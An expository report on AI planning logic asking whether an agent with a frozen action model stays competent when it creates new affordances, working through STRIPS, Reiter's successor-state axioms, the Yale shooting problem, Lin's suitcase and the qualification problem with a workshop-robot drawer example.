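# Can an agent with a frozen action model stay competent when it creates new affordances?

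## What an action model, an affordance and a freeze are

An action model is an artificial agent's description of when each of its actions is possible and what each one changes. Robots and planning programs have used such models since about 1970 because an agent that can predict the results of its actions can choose a whole sequence of them before it starts. Agents also alter their surroundings as they work, and some of these changes make new actions possible. For example, a robot that builds a ramp can reach a higher shelf, and a program that writes a script can rename ten thousand files with one command. Whether an agent can make good use of what it has built if its action model stays exactly as it was beforehand is a question about planning and logic. It has recently become a question about safety too, since one way to limit an AI system might be to keep what it knows from changing.

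### Action models

The classic format comes from STRIPS (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a problem-solving program for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. STRIPS describes every action by an operator with a name, preconditions and effects. For example, the operator push(u, x, y) stands for the robot pushing object u from place x to place y. Its preconditions are that the object and the robot are both at x. Its effects are a delete list of facts that stop being true (object at x, robot at x) and an add list of facts that become true (object at y, robot at y). To predict the result of a push, the program takes its current description of the room, removes the facts on the delete list and adds the facts on the add list. Everything else in the description stays the same.

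Nilsson and Fikes distinguished an operator from the routine it stands for. Running the routine turns the robot's wheels, whereas applying the operator is a step in planning and moves nothing. The operator predicts only the effects someone wrote into it, so its predictions can differ from what physically happens when the routine runs.

Real actions also fail some of the time. Plain add and delete lists can't represent this, so modelers usually give each outcome a probability. In an example from *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024), shutting down a computer that is on turns it off with probability 0.9 and leaves it on with probability 0.1. In general, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. These probabilities, for every state and action, make up the environment's transition function.

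An agent usually has only an approximation of that function. Any approximation that predicts the next state from the present state and an action counts as a world model, whether it takes the form of a table, a physics simulator or a neural network. An action model in the STRIPS style is one kind of world model, with the conditions and changes spelled out action by action. (Nilsson and Fikes themselves used "world model" for the robot's list of current facts, which is a different thing.)

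A fluent is a fact that actions can change, such as whether a drawer is open. Agents keep their fluents up to date by predicting and observing. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe someone who flips a switch, sees that the light is still off, and concludes that the bulb has broken or the power is out. That person has learned about the state of the house but not about how switches work. An agent with a fixed action model can likewise keep learning about the state of the world, but it cannot learn that one of its actions does more or less than the model lists.

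### Affordances

The word "affordance" comes from psychology. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book on visual perception, Gibson says he made up the noun to mean what an environment offers an animal, whether good or harmful. Affordances depend on the animal's body. A human hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one, and an adult can sit on a ledge that is too high for a child.

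Affordances in this sense exist whether or not anyone notices them, and people can miss real ones or perceive ones that aren't there. An adult who mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway walks into it. In a well-known experiment, babies patted a sturdy sheet of glass that extended over a drop, and many refused to crawl onto it, though it would have held them. The idea included the making of new affordances from early on. Gibson observed that people change what their surroundings afford by rebuilding them, as when they cut stairs into a steep slope.

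*What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) defines affordances more exactly for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. Each action a has an intent, I_a(s), which is the probability distribution of next states that the action is supposed to produce from state s. The distance between the intent and the actual distribution, P(· | s, a), is measured on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If this distance is no greater than a chosen tolerance ε, the action achieves its intent in that state. The affordances are all the pairs (s, a) that pass this test. On a walled grid, "move left" passes everywhere except in the squares against the left wall. Making coffee passes wherever there is a coffee machine, even when it is a bad idea, because the test only measures whether an action would work.

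The test uses the true transition function, so an affordance is a fact about the agent and its surroundings, separate from the agent's beliefs about it. Langley, Sridharan and Meadows, in *Representation, Use, and Acquisition of Affordances in Cognitive Systems*, also distinguish affordances in the environment from an agent's internal representation of them. Mistakes in that representation can undermine planning. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, gave a simulated robot arm a three-block stacking task and a perfect simulator to plan with, then varied the accuracy of its information about which actions would work. With bad information, the search for a plan failed badly, especially when the arm could examine only a few options. This is only one small task, but it separates the ability to predict what an action will do from the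 ability to pick out the actions worth predicting.

Taken literally, the formal definition means that an agent cannot create an affordance. The transition function already determines which state-action pairs count as affordances, including pairs for states that nobody has ever reached. A robot that builds a ramp has moved the world into a state where more of its actions work. An affordance can therefore be new only relative to something, and for an agent that plans, the natural reference point is its model.

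### A stuck drawer

A workshop robot might have four actions: pick up, place, push and pull. One drawer has jammed, and pulling its handle doesn't open it. The robot picks up a steel bar from the bench, wedges one end into the drawer's handle and pushes the other end. The bar acts as a lever, and the drawer slides open.

This scene contains several kinds of new possibility. The literature has no settled names for them, so the labels "unlocked", "composed" and "unmodelled" are this report's own.

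An *unlocked affordance* is an action already in the model whose preconditions the agent has just made true. Suppose the model lists picking up as possible for any object within reach, and a wrench is out of reach in a shut drawer. Once the robot opens the drawer, it can take the wrench. The robot has to update the fluent for the drawer, but the model can stay the same.

A *composed affordance* is a new procedure or tool built entirely from actions that the model already describes correctly. Suppose the robot's description of pushing says that pushing the free end of a bar moves whatever the other end is wedged into. The robot can then find, by planning alone, a sequence of picking up, placing and pushing a bar that opens a drawer, even if it has never seen a drawer opened that way. It can also save the sequence as a single step.

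Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) extended STRIPS in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* so that it could take a finished plan, replace the particular boxes and rooms with blanks, and store the result as a "macro action". The program could work out what a macro required by collecting everything a step needed that earlier steps did not supply. Stored macros shortened planning for similar tasks and let the program find much longer plans than before. The basic operators stayed the same, so the program expanded its repertoire without changing its action model.

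An *unmodelled affordance* depends on an object, condition or effect that the model does not represent. Suppose the model lacks the line about levers, so that pushing has only the two short lists that Nilsson and Fikes gave it. The model now predicts that pushing the bar will move the bar and leave the drawer shut, but the drawer opens. The robot would never plan to open the drawer this way, because in its model no sequence of operators ends with the drawer open. If it pushed the bar by accident, it would see the result and update its fluents, but with a frozen model it would not expect the drawer to open the next time. If the robot also has no fluent for "bar wedged in handle", the same push has different results in two situations that look identical to it.

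Whether the lever trick counts as composed or unmodelled depends on how generally the model describes pushing, even though the physics is the same. A list of operators misses levers unless someone thought to include them, but a good physics simulator covers arrangements of bars and handles that its makers never considered. Freezing the simulator would therefore limit the robot much less.

Langley and colleagues propose a similar division in how agents acquire affordances. In their theory, an agent learns primitive affordances by trying things and comparing successes with failures, and works out complex ones by analysing parts it already understands. They did not implement an agent to test this. If they are right, an agent with a frozen action model can't learn new primitive affordances by trial and error, but it can still work out complex ones by analysis.

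The closest published concept to the unmodelled case is the "MacGyver problem", named after the television agent who improvises tools from everyday objects. *The MacGyver Test* (Sarathy and Scheutz, 2017) distinguishes everything that an agent of a given build could perceive and do from the smaller part that it is aware of. A MacGyver problem has a goal that the agent can reach within the larger set but not within the smaller one. In the paper's example, a robot must tighten a screw after its screwdriver has gone missing, and there is a coin nearby. The robot's planning operators let it select only tools meant for that fastener, which rules out the coin. To succeed, it has to extend its description of what it can do, by observation, advice or introspection. Sarathy and Scheutz also proved that deciding whether a problem is of this type is possible in principle but intractable in general,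 so a stuck agent has no efficient way to tell whether it lacks knowledge or the task is impossible.

*Tool Macgyvering* (2019) instead grades improvised solutions by how far they depart from a reference solution. A robot may replace only the object, change the action as well, or even produce a different effect that still meets the goal, such as attaching two boards without tightening the screw. These grades reflect how difficult the improvisation is, but not whether the robot's model already covers the substitute. Once the model is frozen, the robot's competence with the substitute depends on that coverage.

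### What a freeze can cover

A frozen action model is one that the agent's experience cannot change. The STRIPS robot of 1972 had one, because its operators stayed as the programmers had written them even as it accumulated macros.

Freezing a neural network's weights is different from freezing an action model. The weights are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) says that developers usually train a large language model, freeze its weights, evaluate the result and then deploy it. On this account, a chatbot that recalls a user's name or reads an uploaded file only looks up information, without changing its weights.

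However, looking something up can be enough to change an action model. Suppose a language model controls the workshop robot and keeps a file of notes. After the lucky push, it writes down that a bar wedged into the handle opens a stuck drawer, and the next morning it reads the note and plans accordingly. Its weights are unchanged, but the system now has a correct description of an effect that it lacked the day before. Weights can also change while the action model stays frozen, as when an engineer retrains the network that recognises bars and drawers without changing any operators.

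The widest freeze covers the whole system: the weights, the memory, the stored files, the tools, and the surrounding software that supplies them (the harness). In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues call a system "frozen" only if it carries nothing over from one turn or session to the next. They classify all other systems by where they adapt, which may be in the text of the current session, an external store, or the parameters. By this definition, a chatbot with a memory is already learning after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative excludes memory from continual learning, mainly because a developer can delete a harmful document but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That is a fair reason to separate them when the concern is repair, but the broader definition fits the drawer example better, because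 a line in a notes file can supply the missing effect just as well as a changed weight can.

### Competence, and a question in two parts

Raw success rates depend on how hard the goals are, so a fair measure compares an agent with the best that any agent could do in the same position. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) does this with a failure rate, δ. An agent with failure rate δ reaches each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the probability that an optimal agent would. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must repair a machine or alert an engineer. If the best possible choices would succeed 90 times in 100 and the robot succeeds 81 times, δ is 0.1, regardless of which option the robot chose or how it decided.

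Richens and colleagues require the bound to hold for every goal up to a given complexity. This is strict, because a single goal that the optimal agent sometimes reaches and the robot never does raises δ to 1. A looser sense of competence suits experimental results better. It measures how often an agent reaches its goals compared with the best possible agent in the same environment.

Either way, the standard for competence can change. That standard is the optimal agent, which makes the best choices given how the world really works and so takes levers into account. If someone leaves a steel bar in the workshop, the optimal agent can open more stuck drawers. A robot whose frozen model omits levers opens only as many as before, so its competence falls relative to that standard.

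This is why the question has two parts. The first is whether an agent with a frozen action model stays competent while it makes things that open up new actions. The second is whether the freeze limits what the agent can do. A robot might keep falling further behind the optimal agent and still do more kinds of jobs by opening drawers and storing procedures. It might also cause effects that its model leaves out, which would matter to anyone relying on the freeze as a limit.

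Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues review three old problems in the logic of action that bear on both parts. The frame problem is how to describe an action without listing everything it leaves unchanged. The ramification problem is how to describe an action without listing all its indirect consequences, such as the wrench coming within reach when the drawer opens. The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition an action needs in order to have its normal effect. For example, the rule "pulling the handle opens the drawer" worked until the drawer jammed.

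## The frame and ramification problems

To plan more than one step ahead, an agent has to know what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. A robot that picks up a steel bar and walks to a drawer needs to conclude that the bar is still in its hand and the drawer is still shut. People draw such conclusions without noticing, but in a logical theory each one requires a premise. The usual way of supplying these premises determines what a frozen action model gets wrong.

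### What an action leaves alone

McCarthy and Hayes (1969) introduced both the frame problem and the situation calculus. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues call the situation calculus the first formalism devoted to reasoning about actions. In its notation, S₀ is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. Fluents take a situation as their last argument, so Open(d, s) means that drawer d is open in situation s. Poss(a, s) means that action a is possible in s.

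An effect axiom states what an action changes. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, give the example of a robot r that drops a fragile object x:

Fragile(x) → Broken(x, do(drop(r, x), s))

This axiom implies nothing about the object's colour. To conclude that a red vase is still red after it is dropped and breaks, the theory needs a frame axiom stating that dropping an object doesn't change its colour. It needs further frame axioms for other actions that don't change the colour, such as opening a door, using the phone, turning on a light and electing a new Prime Minister of Canada.

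Each pairing of an action with a fluent may need two frame axioms, one for when the fluent stays true and one for when it stays false. With A actions and F fluents, that makes roughly 2 × A × F axioms, or about 20,000 for 100 of each. The total is slightly lower because in a few pairs the action does change the fluent. An agent that builds things keeps producing new facts to track, and each new fluent adds about 200 axioms, two for each of the 100 actions.

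STRIPS avoids the frame problem by carrying over every fact that an operator's delete list doesn't mention. This is correct only if the lists are complete. The best-known solution in logic relies on the same assumption but makes it explicit, so its consequences are easier to follow.

### Reiter's successor-state axiom

Reiter (1991), building on work by Pednault, Haas and Schubert, showed how to generate all the frame axioms from the effect axioms. Brachman and Levesque derive this result in steps, which the drawer example can illustrate.

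The first step collects everything the model contains about how drawers open and shut. Suppose that pulling a drawer opens it unless it has jammed, and that pushing the drawer itself shuts it:

a = pull(d) ∧ ¬Jammed(d, s) → Open(d, do(a, s))

a = push(d) → ¬Open(d, do(a, s))

One can always merge a fluent's effect axioms, however many there are, into a pair like this, with one axiom for the fluent becoming true and one for it becoming false.

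The second step assumes that these conditions are complete. If a drawer was shut and is open after action a, then a must have been a pull on that drawer, and the drawer can't have been jammed. If a drawer was open and is now shut, then a must have been a push on it. Brachman and Levesque call these statements explanation closure axioms and point out that they are frame axioms in another form. If only a pull on an unjammed drawer can open it, then a shut drawer stays shut after any other action. One sentence now covers picking up a wrench, using the phone and so on, because the variable a ranges over all actions.

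The last step adds two technical assumptions. No action both opens and shuts the same drawer in the same situation, and actions with different names are different actions. The effect axioms and the closure axioms are then logically equivalent to a single successor-state axiom:

Open(d, do(a, s)) ↔ [a = pull(d) ∧ ¬Jammed(d, s)] ∨ [Open(d, s) ∧ a ≠ push(d)]

In words, a drawer is open after an action if the action was a pull on it and it wasn't jammed, or if it was already open and the action wasn't a push on it.

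A theory with 100 actions and 100 fluents now needs 100 successor-state axioms, 100 precondition axioms and the assumption about names, instead of about 20,000 frame axioms. The successor-state axioms stay short as long as few actions affect each fluent.

The drawback is that the second step assumes the effect axioms are complete. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure* describes Reiter's method as meant for cases where the known effect axioms cover every way the changes of interest can happen. Vo and Foo (2011), in *Reasoning about Action*, call this assumption "domain omniscience" because it lets a fluent change only if the reasoner knows of an action that might change it. Someone modeling a small, closed workshop can perhaps list every way a drawer opens. But an agent that keeps rearranging the workshop can create new ways to open the drawer that the unchanged axioms don't cover.

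### The wedged bar in logic

Suppose the drawer is jammed shut in S₀, and the bar is already wedged into its handle. To predict what happens when the robot pushes the bar, we substitute a = push(bar) into the successor-state axiom. The first bracket is false because pushing the bar is a different action from pulling the drawer, and the second is false because the drawer wasn't open beforehand. The theory therefore proves ¬Open(drawer, do(push(bar), S₀)), which means that the drawer stays shut, but in the workshop the drawer opens.

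The completeness assumption produces this error. The two effect axioms alone don't imply anything about the drawer after a push on the bar, and a cautious agent could treat the outcome as unknown. But that agent also couldn't conclude that the drawer stays shut while it picks up a wrench, so it could hardly plan at all. An agent that plans with such a theory therefore needs some form of closure, which turns a gap in the theory into a false prediction.

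A correct theory needs one more clause in the axiom, where b can be any object:

Open(d, do(a, s)) ↔ [a = pull(d) ∧ ¬Jammed(d, s)] ∨ ∃b [a = push(b) ∧ Wedged(b, d, s)] ∨ [Open(d, s) ∧ a ≠ push(d)]

It also needs a successor-state axiom for the new fluent Wedged, specifying that placing a bar in a handle makes it wedged and removing the bar ends that. Both additions change the action model, so freezing the model prevents them.

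The error extends to whole plans. If nothing in the model can unjam a drawer, the original axiom implies that a jammed drawer stays shut after any finite number of actions, and therefore that no plan can open it. Sarathy and Scheutz showed that a stuck agent has no efficient general way to tell missing knowledge from an impossible task. A robot that trusted this frozen theory would still conclude, wrongly, that the task is impossible.

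If the robot pushed the bar by accident and added what it saw to the theory as a fact about do(push(bar), S₀), the theory would contain a contradiction, from which anything follows in classical logic. Practical systems avoid this by overwriting the fluent and replanning from the observed state, which leaves the faulty axiom in place. In *On Action Theory Change*, Varzinczak (2014) treats discovering an unknown side effect as a reason to revise the laws of action, which an agent with a frozen model can't do.

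Closure also makes damaging plans look safe. Unless the model lists breakage among the effects of pushing a bar, the theory implies that the handle survives the push, regardless of force. A planner that checks its plans for damage would therefore accept a plan that pushes hard enough to break the handle.

Unlocked affordances cause no such trouble. Suppose an unjammed drawer holds a wrench, and in the model, the robot can pick up an object if its hand is empty and any drawer containing the object is open. Pulling the drawer makes Open true by the successor-state axiom, which makes Poss(pickup(wrench), s) true. The robot has gained an action that its original axioms describe correctly.

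Composed affordances are safe too, if their parts are. Brachman and Levesque show this with GOLOG, a programming language for robots in which loops, conditionals and sequences all reduce to primitive actions. Their example procedure, ClearTable, picks up a block and puts it on the floor while any block remains on the table. With blocks A and B on the table, the interpreter derives four actions: pick up A, put A on the floor, pick up B, put B on the floor. ClearTable has no effect axioms or frame axioms of its own. The formula for a sequence requires only an intermediate situation where the first part ends and the second begins, so the axioms for the steps determine everything the procedure changes or leaves alone.

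The same goes for a drawer-opening procedure that wedges a bar and pushes it. The theory proves that the procedure works if the axiom includes the lever clause, but otherwise the error carries over and the theory proves that the procedure ends with the drawer shut. Storing and reusing procedures therefore can't repair a false prediction about one of their steps.

This version of the situation calculus cannot represent one kind of new possibility, which arises when the robot builds something that goes on working by itself. Brachman and Levesque list among the formalism's limits that it covers only known actions, with no hidden outside actions and no unnamed events. If the robot builds a fan and leaves it running beside a stack of papers, the papers move while the robot is doing something else. The axioms can only attribute a change to the action the robot has just taken, and none of its actions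 moves paper.

### Why defaults don't solve the problem

A natural response is to make persistence a default, so that a fluent keeps its value unless there is reason to think otherwise. An agent would then conclude provisionally that the drawer stays shut, and could withdraw that conclusion without contradicting itself if it saw the drawer open. Vo and Foo recount that when logics of this kind appeared around 1980, many researchers believed these logics had solved the frame problem.

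Hanks and McDermott showed in the mid-1980s that the obvious way of writing the default fails on a small example, the Yale shooting problem. An agent loads a gun, waits, and shoots someone who is alive at the start, and the theory contains a rule that shooting a loaded gun kills the victim. The default uses McCarthy's technique of circumscription, which counts each change an action makes to a fluent as an abnormality and keeps only the histories with a minimal set of abnormalities.

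In the expected history, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the victim dies, so the abnormality is that shooting changes "alive". In another history, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim survives, so the abnormality is that waiting changes "loaded". Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues explain that neither set of abnormalities contains the other. Minimising abnormality therefore gives no reason to prefer the first history, so the theory can't conclude that the victim dies.

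The same thing happens in the workshop, even if the model includes levers. Suppose the robot wedges the bar, waits, and pushes. In one history the drawer opens. In the other, the bar slips out for no reason during the wait and the drawer stays shut. Both histories include the change caused by wedging, and each adds one abnormality, since pushing changes "open" in the first and waiting changes "wedged" in the second. Minimising abnormality again can't decide between them, so a planner that relied on this default couldn't prove that a good plan works.

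Researchers proposed many repairs. Shoham preferred histories in which changes happen as late as possible, which gives the right answer for the gun but fails on other examples. Baker changed which parts of the theory may vary during the minimisation. This works for the shooting problem, but Vo and Foo note that it needs extra axioms, including one that closes the list of objects. Turner blocked inferences that run backward in time, from the victim's survival to an unloaded gun. But an agent that finds the victim alive after the shot needs to reason backward to work out what went wrong.

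Better default logics can solve the Yale shooting problem, but none of them can add knowledge of levers to a model that lacks it. A frozen model without that knowledge gives the agent no reason to expect a push to open the drawer, so the agent predicts by default that the drawer will stay shut. It can withdraw that conclusion after the push, but it will reach the same conclusion before the next push. Defaults make the mistake easier to recover from but no less frequent.

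### Indirect effects

The lever was missing from the direct effects of pushing. Many other effects arise through a chain of events. In an example from Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, flipping a switch turns on a bulb, the bulb lights the room, and someone can now sit there and read. It would be odd to list reading among the effects of flipping a switch. In Thielscher's *Ramification and Causality* (1997), a switch turns off a light, someone in the dark runs into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, and the set implodes and triggers the fire alarm.

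Handling such chains is the ramification problem, which Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues credit to Finger (1987). Thielscher disputes the customary credit, arguing that the thesis usually cited was about using the logical consequences of goals to narrow a planner's search.

Recognizing even an unlocked affordance can depend on how the model handles indirect effects. In the wrench example, the precondition for picking something up mentioned the drawer directly. If the model instead has a separate fluent for "within reach", and nothing connects it to the drawer, the closure assumption implies that the wrench is still out of reach after the drawer opens. The agent then can't tell that it could pick up the wrench, even though the action is in its model and the precondition is true in the world.

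Models that experts wrote and shared also contain mistakes of this sort. Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, examined a standard planning exercise in which a monkey can walk around, push a box, climb on it and grab bananas. In a widely used library's version, the operator for walking changes only the monkey's location. If the monkey picks up the bananas at location 1 and walks to location 2, the model still places the bananas at location 1. A planner that uses this operator therefore can't find a way to get the bananas to location 2, although the monkey could carry them there.

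### Lin's suitcase

The standard example of the ramification problem is Lin's 1995 suitcase, which has two latches and a spring and opens when both latches are up. *Reformulating the Situation Calculus and the Event Calculus* (2014) uses it for two exercises. The first is to predict what happens when one latch is up and someone flips the other, which is down. The second is to find a plan that opens the suitcase when both latches are down.

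The only direct effect of flipping the first latch is that the latch goes up. The modeler could add a conditional effect to the flip action, so that the suitcase opens if the other latch is already up. That works for a single suitcase but scales badly. Thielscher considers a switch shared by n small circuits, each with its own second switch and bulb. Listing every combination of effects of toggling the shared switch takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ laws, or 2,048 for ten circuits.

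A more economical way is to write down how the suitcase works, once, as a state constraint that must hold in every situation:

Up(latch1, s) ∧ Up(latch2, s) → Open(suitcase, s)

The constraint is too weak to determine what happens. After the flip, the first latch is up. If the second latch stays up, the suitcase has to open, but the constraint also holds if the second latch drops and the suitcase stays shut. Each outcome changes one further fluent, so minimising change doesn't rule out either one. Thielscher makes the same point about a lamp that is on exactly when two switches are closed. When someone closes the first switch, the constraint allows the second to jump open by itself.

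Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, concluded that constraints on truth values alone aren't strong enough and that the theory has to state what causes what. Lin added a predicate Caused(p, v, s), which means that something causes fluent p to have the truth value v in situation s. The rule for the suitcase becomes:

Up(latch1, s) ∧ Up(latch2, s) → Caused(Open, true, s)

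This rule can make the suitcase open, but it can't make a latch drop. If every change must have a cause and nothing causes the second latch to drop, the latch stays up and the suitcase opens. *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications* (McCain and Turner, 1995) uses a similar principle, that the next state should differ as little as possible from the present one and every change should have a cause. *Answer Set Planning* (2022) represents the suitcase similarly, with one-way laws under which two raised latches unlock it and any lowered latch locks it.

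Thielscher adds an example in which the direction of causation depends on what has just happened. A spring connects two switches so that they can't both stay closed. If someone closes one while the other is closed, the other springs open. The direct effect of closing either switch is the same intermediate state, with both closed, but the final state depends on which switch was just closed. A constraint that forbids "both closed" can't determine which switch opens. Thielscher's method can, because it records which change came first and applies only the causal rules triggered by that change.

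Grünwald objected that Lin's predicate has no clear interpretation, since Lin never specified what has to happen in the real world for a fluent "to be caused" to have some value. The objection matters in practice because two careful people writing the rules could disagree about whether a case is causation or mere correlation, though hardly anyone would disagree about a suitcase with a spring.

### What carries over to a newly built device

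An agent that makes things will meet cases that the modeler never wrote down, and which of these it can handle depends on how its model expresses indirect effects. Suppose the robot ties a cord to the second latch and finds that pulling the cord lifts the latch, an effect its model already covers. If the model lists "the suitcase opens" only as an effect of the flip action, the robot will wrongly predict that the suitcase stays shut when it pulls the cord. If the model has a causal rule that the suitcase opens when both latches are up, the robot will predict correctly, because the rule applies however the latches were raised. Lin's later paper describes constraints as independent of actions and says they "work on all actions". One of its examples is a large computer program in which many variables point to the same place in memory. Nobody can list what each assignment does to all the other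 variables, but the rule that pointers to the same location have the same value covers every case.

Some methods carry over less well because they require changes that nobody can make to a frozen model. *Metatheory of actions* solves the frame problem by stating which actions can affect which facts. The method can derive that shooting a loaded gun stops the victim from walking, but only after someone states by hand that shooting can affect walking. If an agent found a new way of killing the victim, someone would have to add another such statement. Plain STRIPS fares worst because, as Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues point out, adding one new fluent, such as "the light is on", requires changes to all of the actions. Thielscher likewise warns that a single new constraint may force the modeler to redefine the whole set of action laws.

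A second suitcase of the same design is a different case because it didn't exist when the rule was written. The rule can still apply if it is about "any suitcase with two latches" rather than one particular suitcase. Lin's 2003 program takes general rules and a finite list of objects for each type, such as blocks 1, 2 and 3, and works out the effects of every action on every object. Lin proved that, for two restricted classes of models, these results still hold when other objects of the same types replace the original ones, even in a larger set. What the program derives about stacking block 1 on block 2 is therefore also true of stacking block a on block c in a set of five.

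The conditions are fairly strict. For instance, an action's direct effects may involve only the objects named in the action, which excludes an explosion that kills everyone nearby. The blocks example meets the conditions, but Lin left the monkey and bananas example to future work, because the bananas move with the monkey only if it is holding them.

Planning research also usually assumes that there are finitely many named objects and that no action creates or destroys any, according to *Planning with Dynamically Changing Domains* (2025). Under that assumption, a robot can rearrange a workshop, but it can't represent having built a second suitcase. Freezing the preconditions and effects of its actions would limit the robot much less if new names could still be added to the object list.

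New kinds of device are the hardest case. Suppose the robot glues a magnet to a lid so that holding a steel bar above the lid lifts it. No rule in the model connects magnets, bars and lids. Lin's program collects every effect and rule in the model that could make a fluent true or false and assumes there are no others, as Reiter did with actions. The completeness assumption therefore remains but now applies to the list of causal rules, so the theory proves that the lid stays down even when the robot holds the bar above it.

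As with the lever, this limits an agent less when its rules are more general. "Closing switch 1 lights the lamp if switch 2 is closed" describes one circuit. With rules about how current flows through any wire, switch or lamp, the robot could deduce what any circuit assembled from those parts would do. Thielscher's procedure for generating causal rules shows what such a deduction needs. From the constraint on the lamp and the information that switches can influence lamps but not each other, it can derive the correct causal rules and omit the false one in which closing one switch opens the other. Both inputs have to be in the model before it is frozen.

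### Whether learned models escape

A neural network that learns to predict the next state from examples avoids the labour of writing a theory by hand, since it contains no frame axioms and nobody has to list its causal rules. A network trained on recordings of a workshop can learn that most things stay put, and it can pick up chains of effects that no programmer would have thought to write down. If the recordings include plenty of levers, then levers aren't an unmodelled possibility for that network.

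However, such a network still returns a prediction for every state and action it receives, so it predicts what will happen to the drawer even if its training data included no wedged bars. In that respect it resembles Reiter's closed theory more than the bare effect axioms, although it can represent uncertainty by spreading probability over several outcomes.

That doubt is of limited help if the network's description of the state omits something important. Suppose the description can't represent "bar wedged in handle", and the bar was wedged in 1 of every 50 pushes in the training data. The drawer opened every time the bar was wedged and never otherwise. The network's best prediction is then a 2 percent chance that the drawer opens. This is right on average, but the true chance is 100 percent when the bar is wedged and zero when it isn't, and the network can't distinguish the two cases. Dupin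 de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe the same effect in people. Shutting down a computer seems like a matter of chance to a layperson, because the computer sometimes stays on, while an expert who knows the relevant conditions can predict whether it will shut down. Reiter's simple solution can't express even the layperson's uncertainty, because it requires every action to have a definite outcome.

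A large language model has a different advantage because it was trained on a great deal of text about levers, latches and magnets. Freezing its weights preserves that knowledge, so it should build far fewer things whose effects it can't predict. Only experiments can show whether it applies the knowledge reliably several steps into a chain of indirect effects.

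## The qualification problem and whether possible uses can be listed in advance

An action model can list every effect of an action correctly and still be wrong about when the action will work, because nobody can list every condition the action needs. This is called the qualification problem. Some theoretical biologists have similarly claimed that nobody can list in advance everything an object could be used for. A frozen action model seems to have both problems, because the agent can't add the obstacles and new uses it discovers.

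### The potato in the tailpipe

*Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1977) introduced the qualification problem with a rule about boats. If people get into a boat on one shore, the boat travels to another shore and they get out, then they are on the other shore. This may fail if a rowboat has a leak or no oars. Adding those two exceptions doesn't complete the rule, because a critic can always think of another. McCarthy's example was a passing hawk that drops a cow turd into the exhaust stack of a diesel boat.

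The better-known example is the potato in the tailpipe, which Ginsberg and Smith also credit to McCarthy in *Reasoning About Action II*. Turning the key starts a car only if there is gas in the tank, the battery is connected, the wiring is intact and there is no potato in the tailpipe. Drivers don't check all this every morning. Even a driver who did couldn't be sure the car would start, because, as Thielscher points out in *The Qualification Problem*, the tailpipe could become clogged while the driver is walking round to the front door.

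Ginsberg and Smith distinguish three difficulties. The agent's language may be unable to express an obstacle, there may be too many obstacles to write down, and there may be too many to check before every action. They address the last two and set the first aside. For a frozen action model, the first is the most serious. Designers can find compact ways to write and check conditions before they freeze the model, but once frozen it cannot add a term it lacks, such as one for exhaust pipes.

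An obstacle may also block only some of an action's effects. Vo and Foo give the example of someone who shoots at a person in a bulletproof jacket. The gun still makes a loud noise and uses up a cartridge, but the victim lives. Likewise, a robot that pulls on a jammed drawer may fail to open it but still loosen the handle. A model that marked the pull as impossible would fail to predict the loosened handle.

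### Assuming that nothing is wrong

McCarthy's proposed solution was circumscription, the technique that ran into trouble with the Yale shooting problem. To circumscribe a predicate is to assume it is true only of the things it must be true of, given the known facts. If the facts imply that three particular drawers are locked, circumscribing "locked" lets us conclude that no other drawer is.

For the qualification problem, the modeler adds a catch-all predicate, Ab, for "abnormal". Applied to the drawer, this gives:

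a = pull(d) ∧ ¬Ab(d, s) → Open(d, do(a, s))

Jammed(d, s) → Ab(d, s)

Locked(d, s) → Ab(d, s)

The first line means that pulling a drawer opens it unless something is wrong with it. The other two lines list known problems, and the list doesn't have to be complete. Circumscribing Ab then lets the robot conclude that a drawer is normal unless the robot's facts imply otherwise, so it can plan to pull the handle without checking anything. If it later learns that the drawer is locked, the conclusion no longer follows.

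Ordinary deduction can't work this way because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Circumscription is nonmonotonic because a new fact can change which sets of abnormalities are minimal, and therefore which conclusions follow.

The assumption will sometimes be wrong, so the agent must be able to withdraw it. Suppose the robot knows that a drawer is neither jammed nor locked, pulls it, and sees it stay shut. If jamming and locking were the only exceptions to the rule, this observation would contradict the theory. With Ab in the rule, the observation implies only that something is wrong with the drawer. The robot can then try a different drawer or ask for help.

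No axiom has changed in this exchange, so a frozen action model can allow for obstacles that nobody foresaw. As McCarthy noted, this requires a language that can refer to "something wrong with the boat" as a thing. The robot also learns very little from the failure. Suppose the drawer stuck because someone had painted it and the paint had dried in the gap. The model contains no law connecting paint to stuck drawers, so the robot will assume that the next freshly painted drawer is normal. If painting drawers is one of its own jobs, it will keep making drawers that it can't open and keep expecting them to open.

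### Obstacles that the agent makes

An agent that changes its surroundings can block its own later actions even when its model includes the obstacle, and simple circumscription handles this badly. In Thielscher's example, a robot can move block A or glue it to the table. A glued block counts as abnormal because it won't move, and both moving and gluing require that the block isn't abnormal. It is sensible to predict that either action would work now, but that moving the block would fail after gluing.

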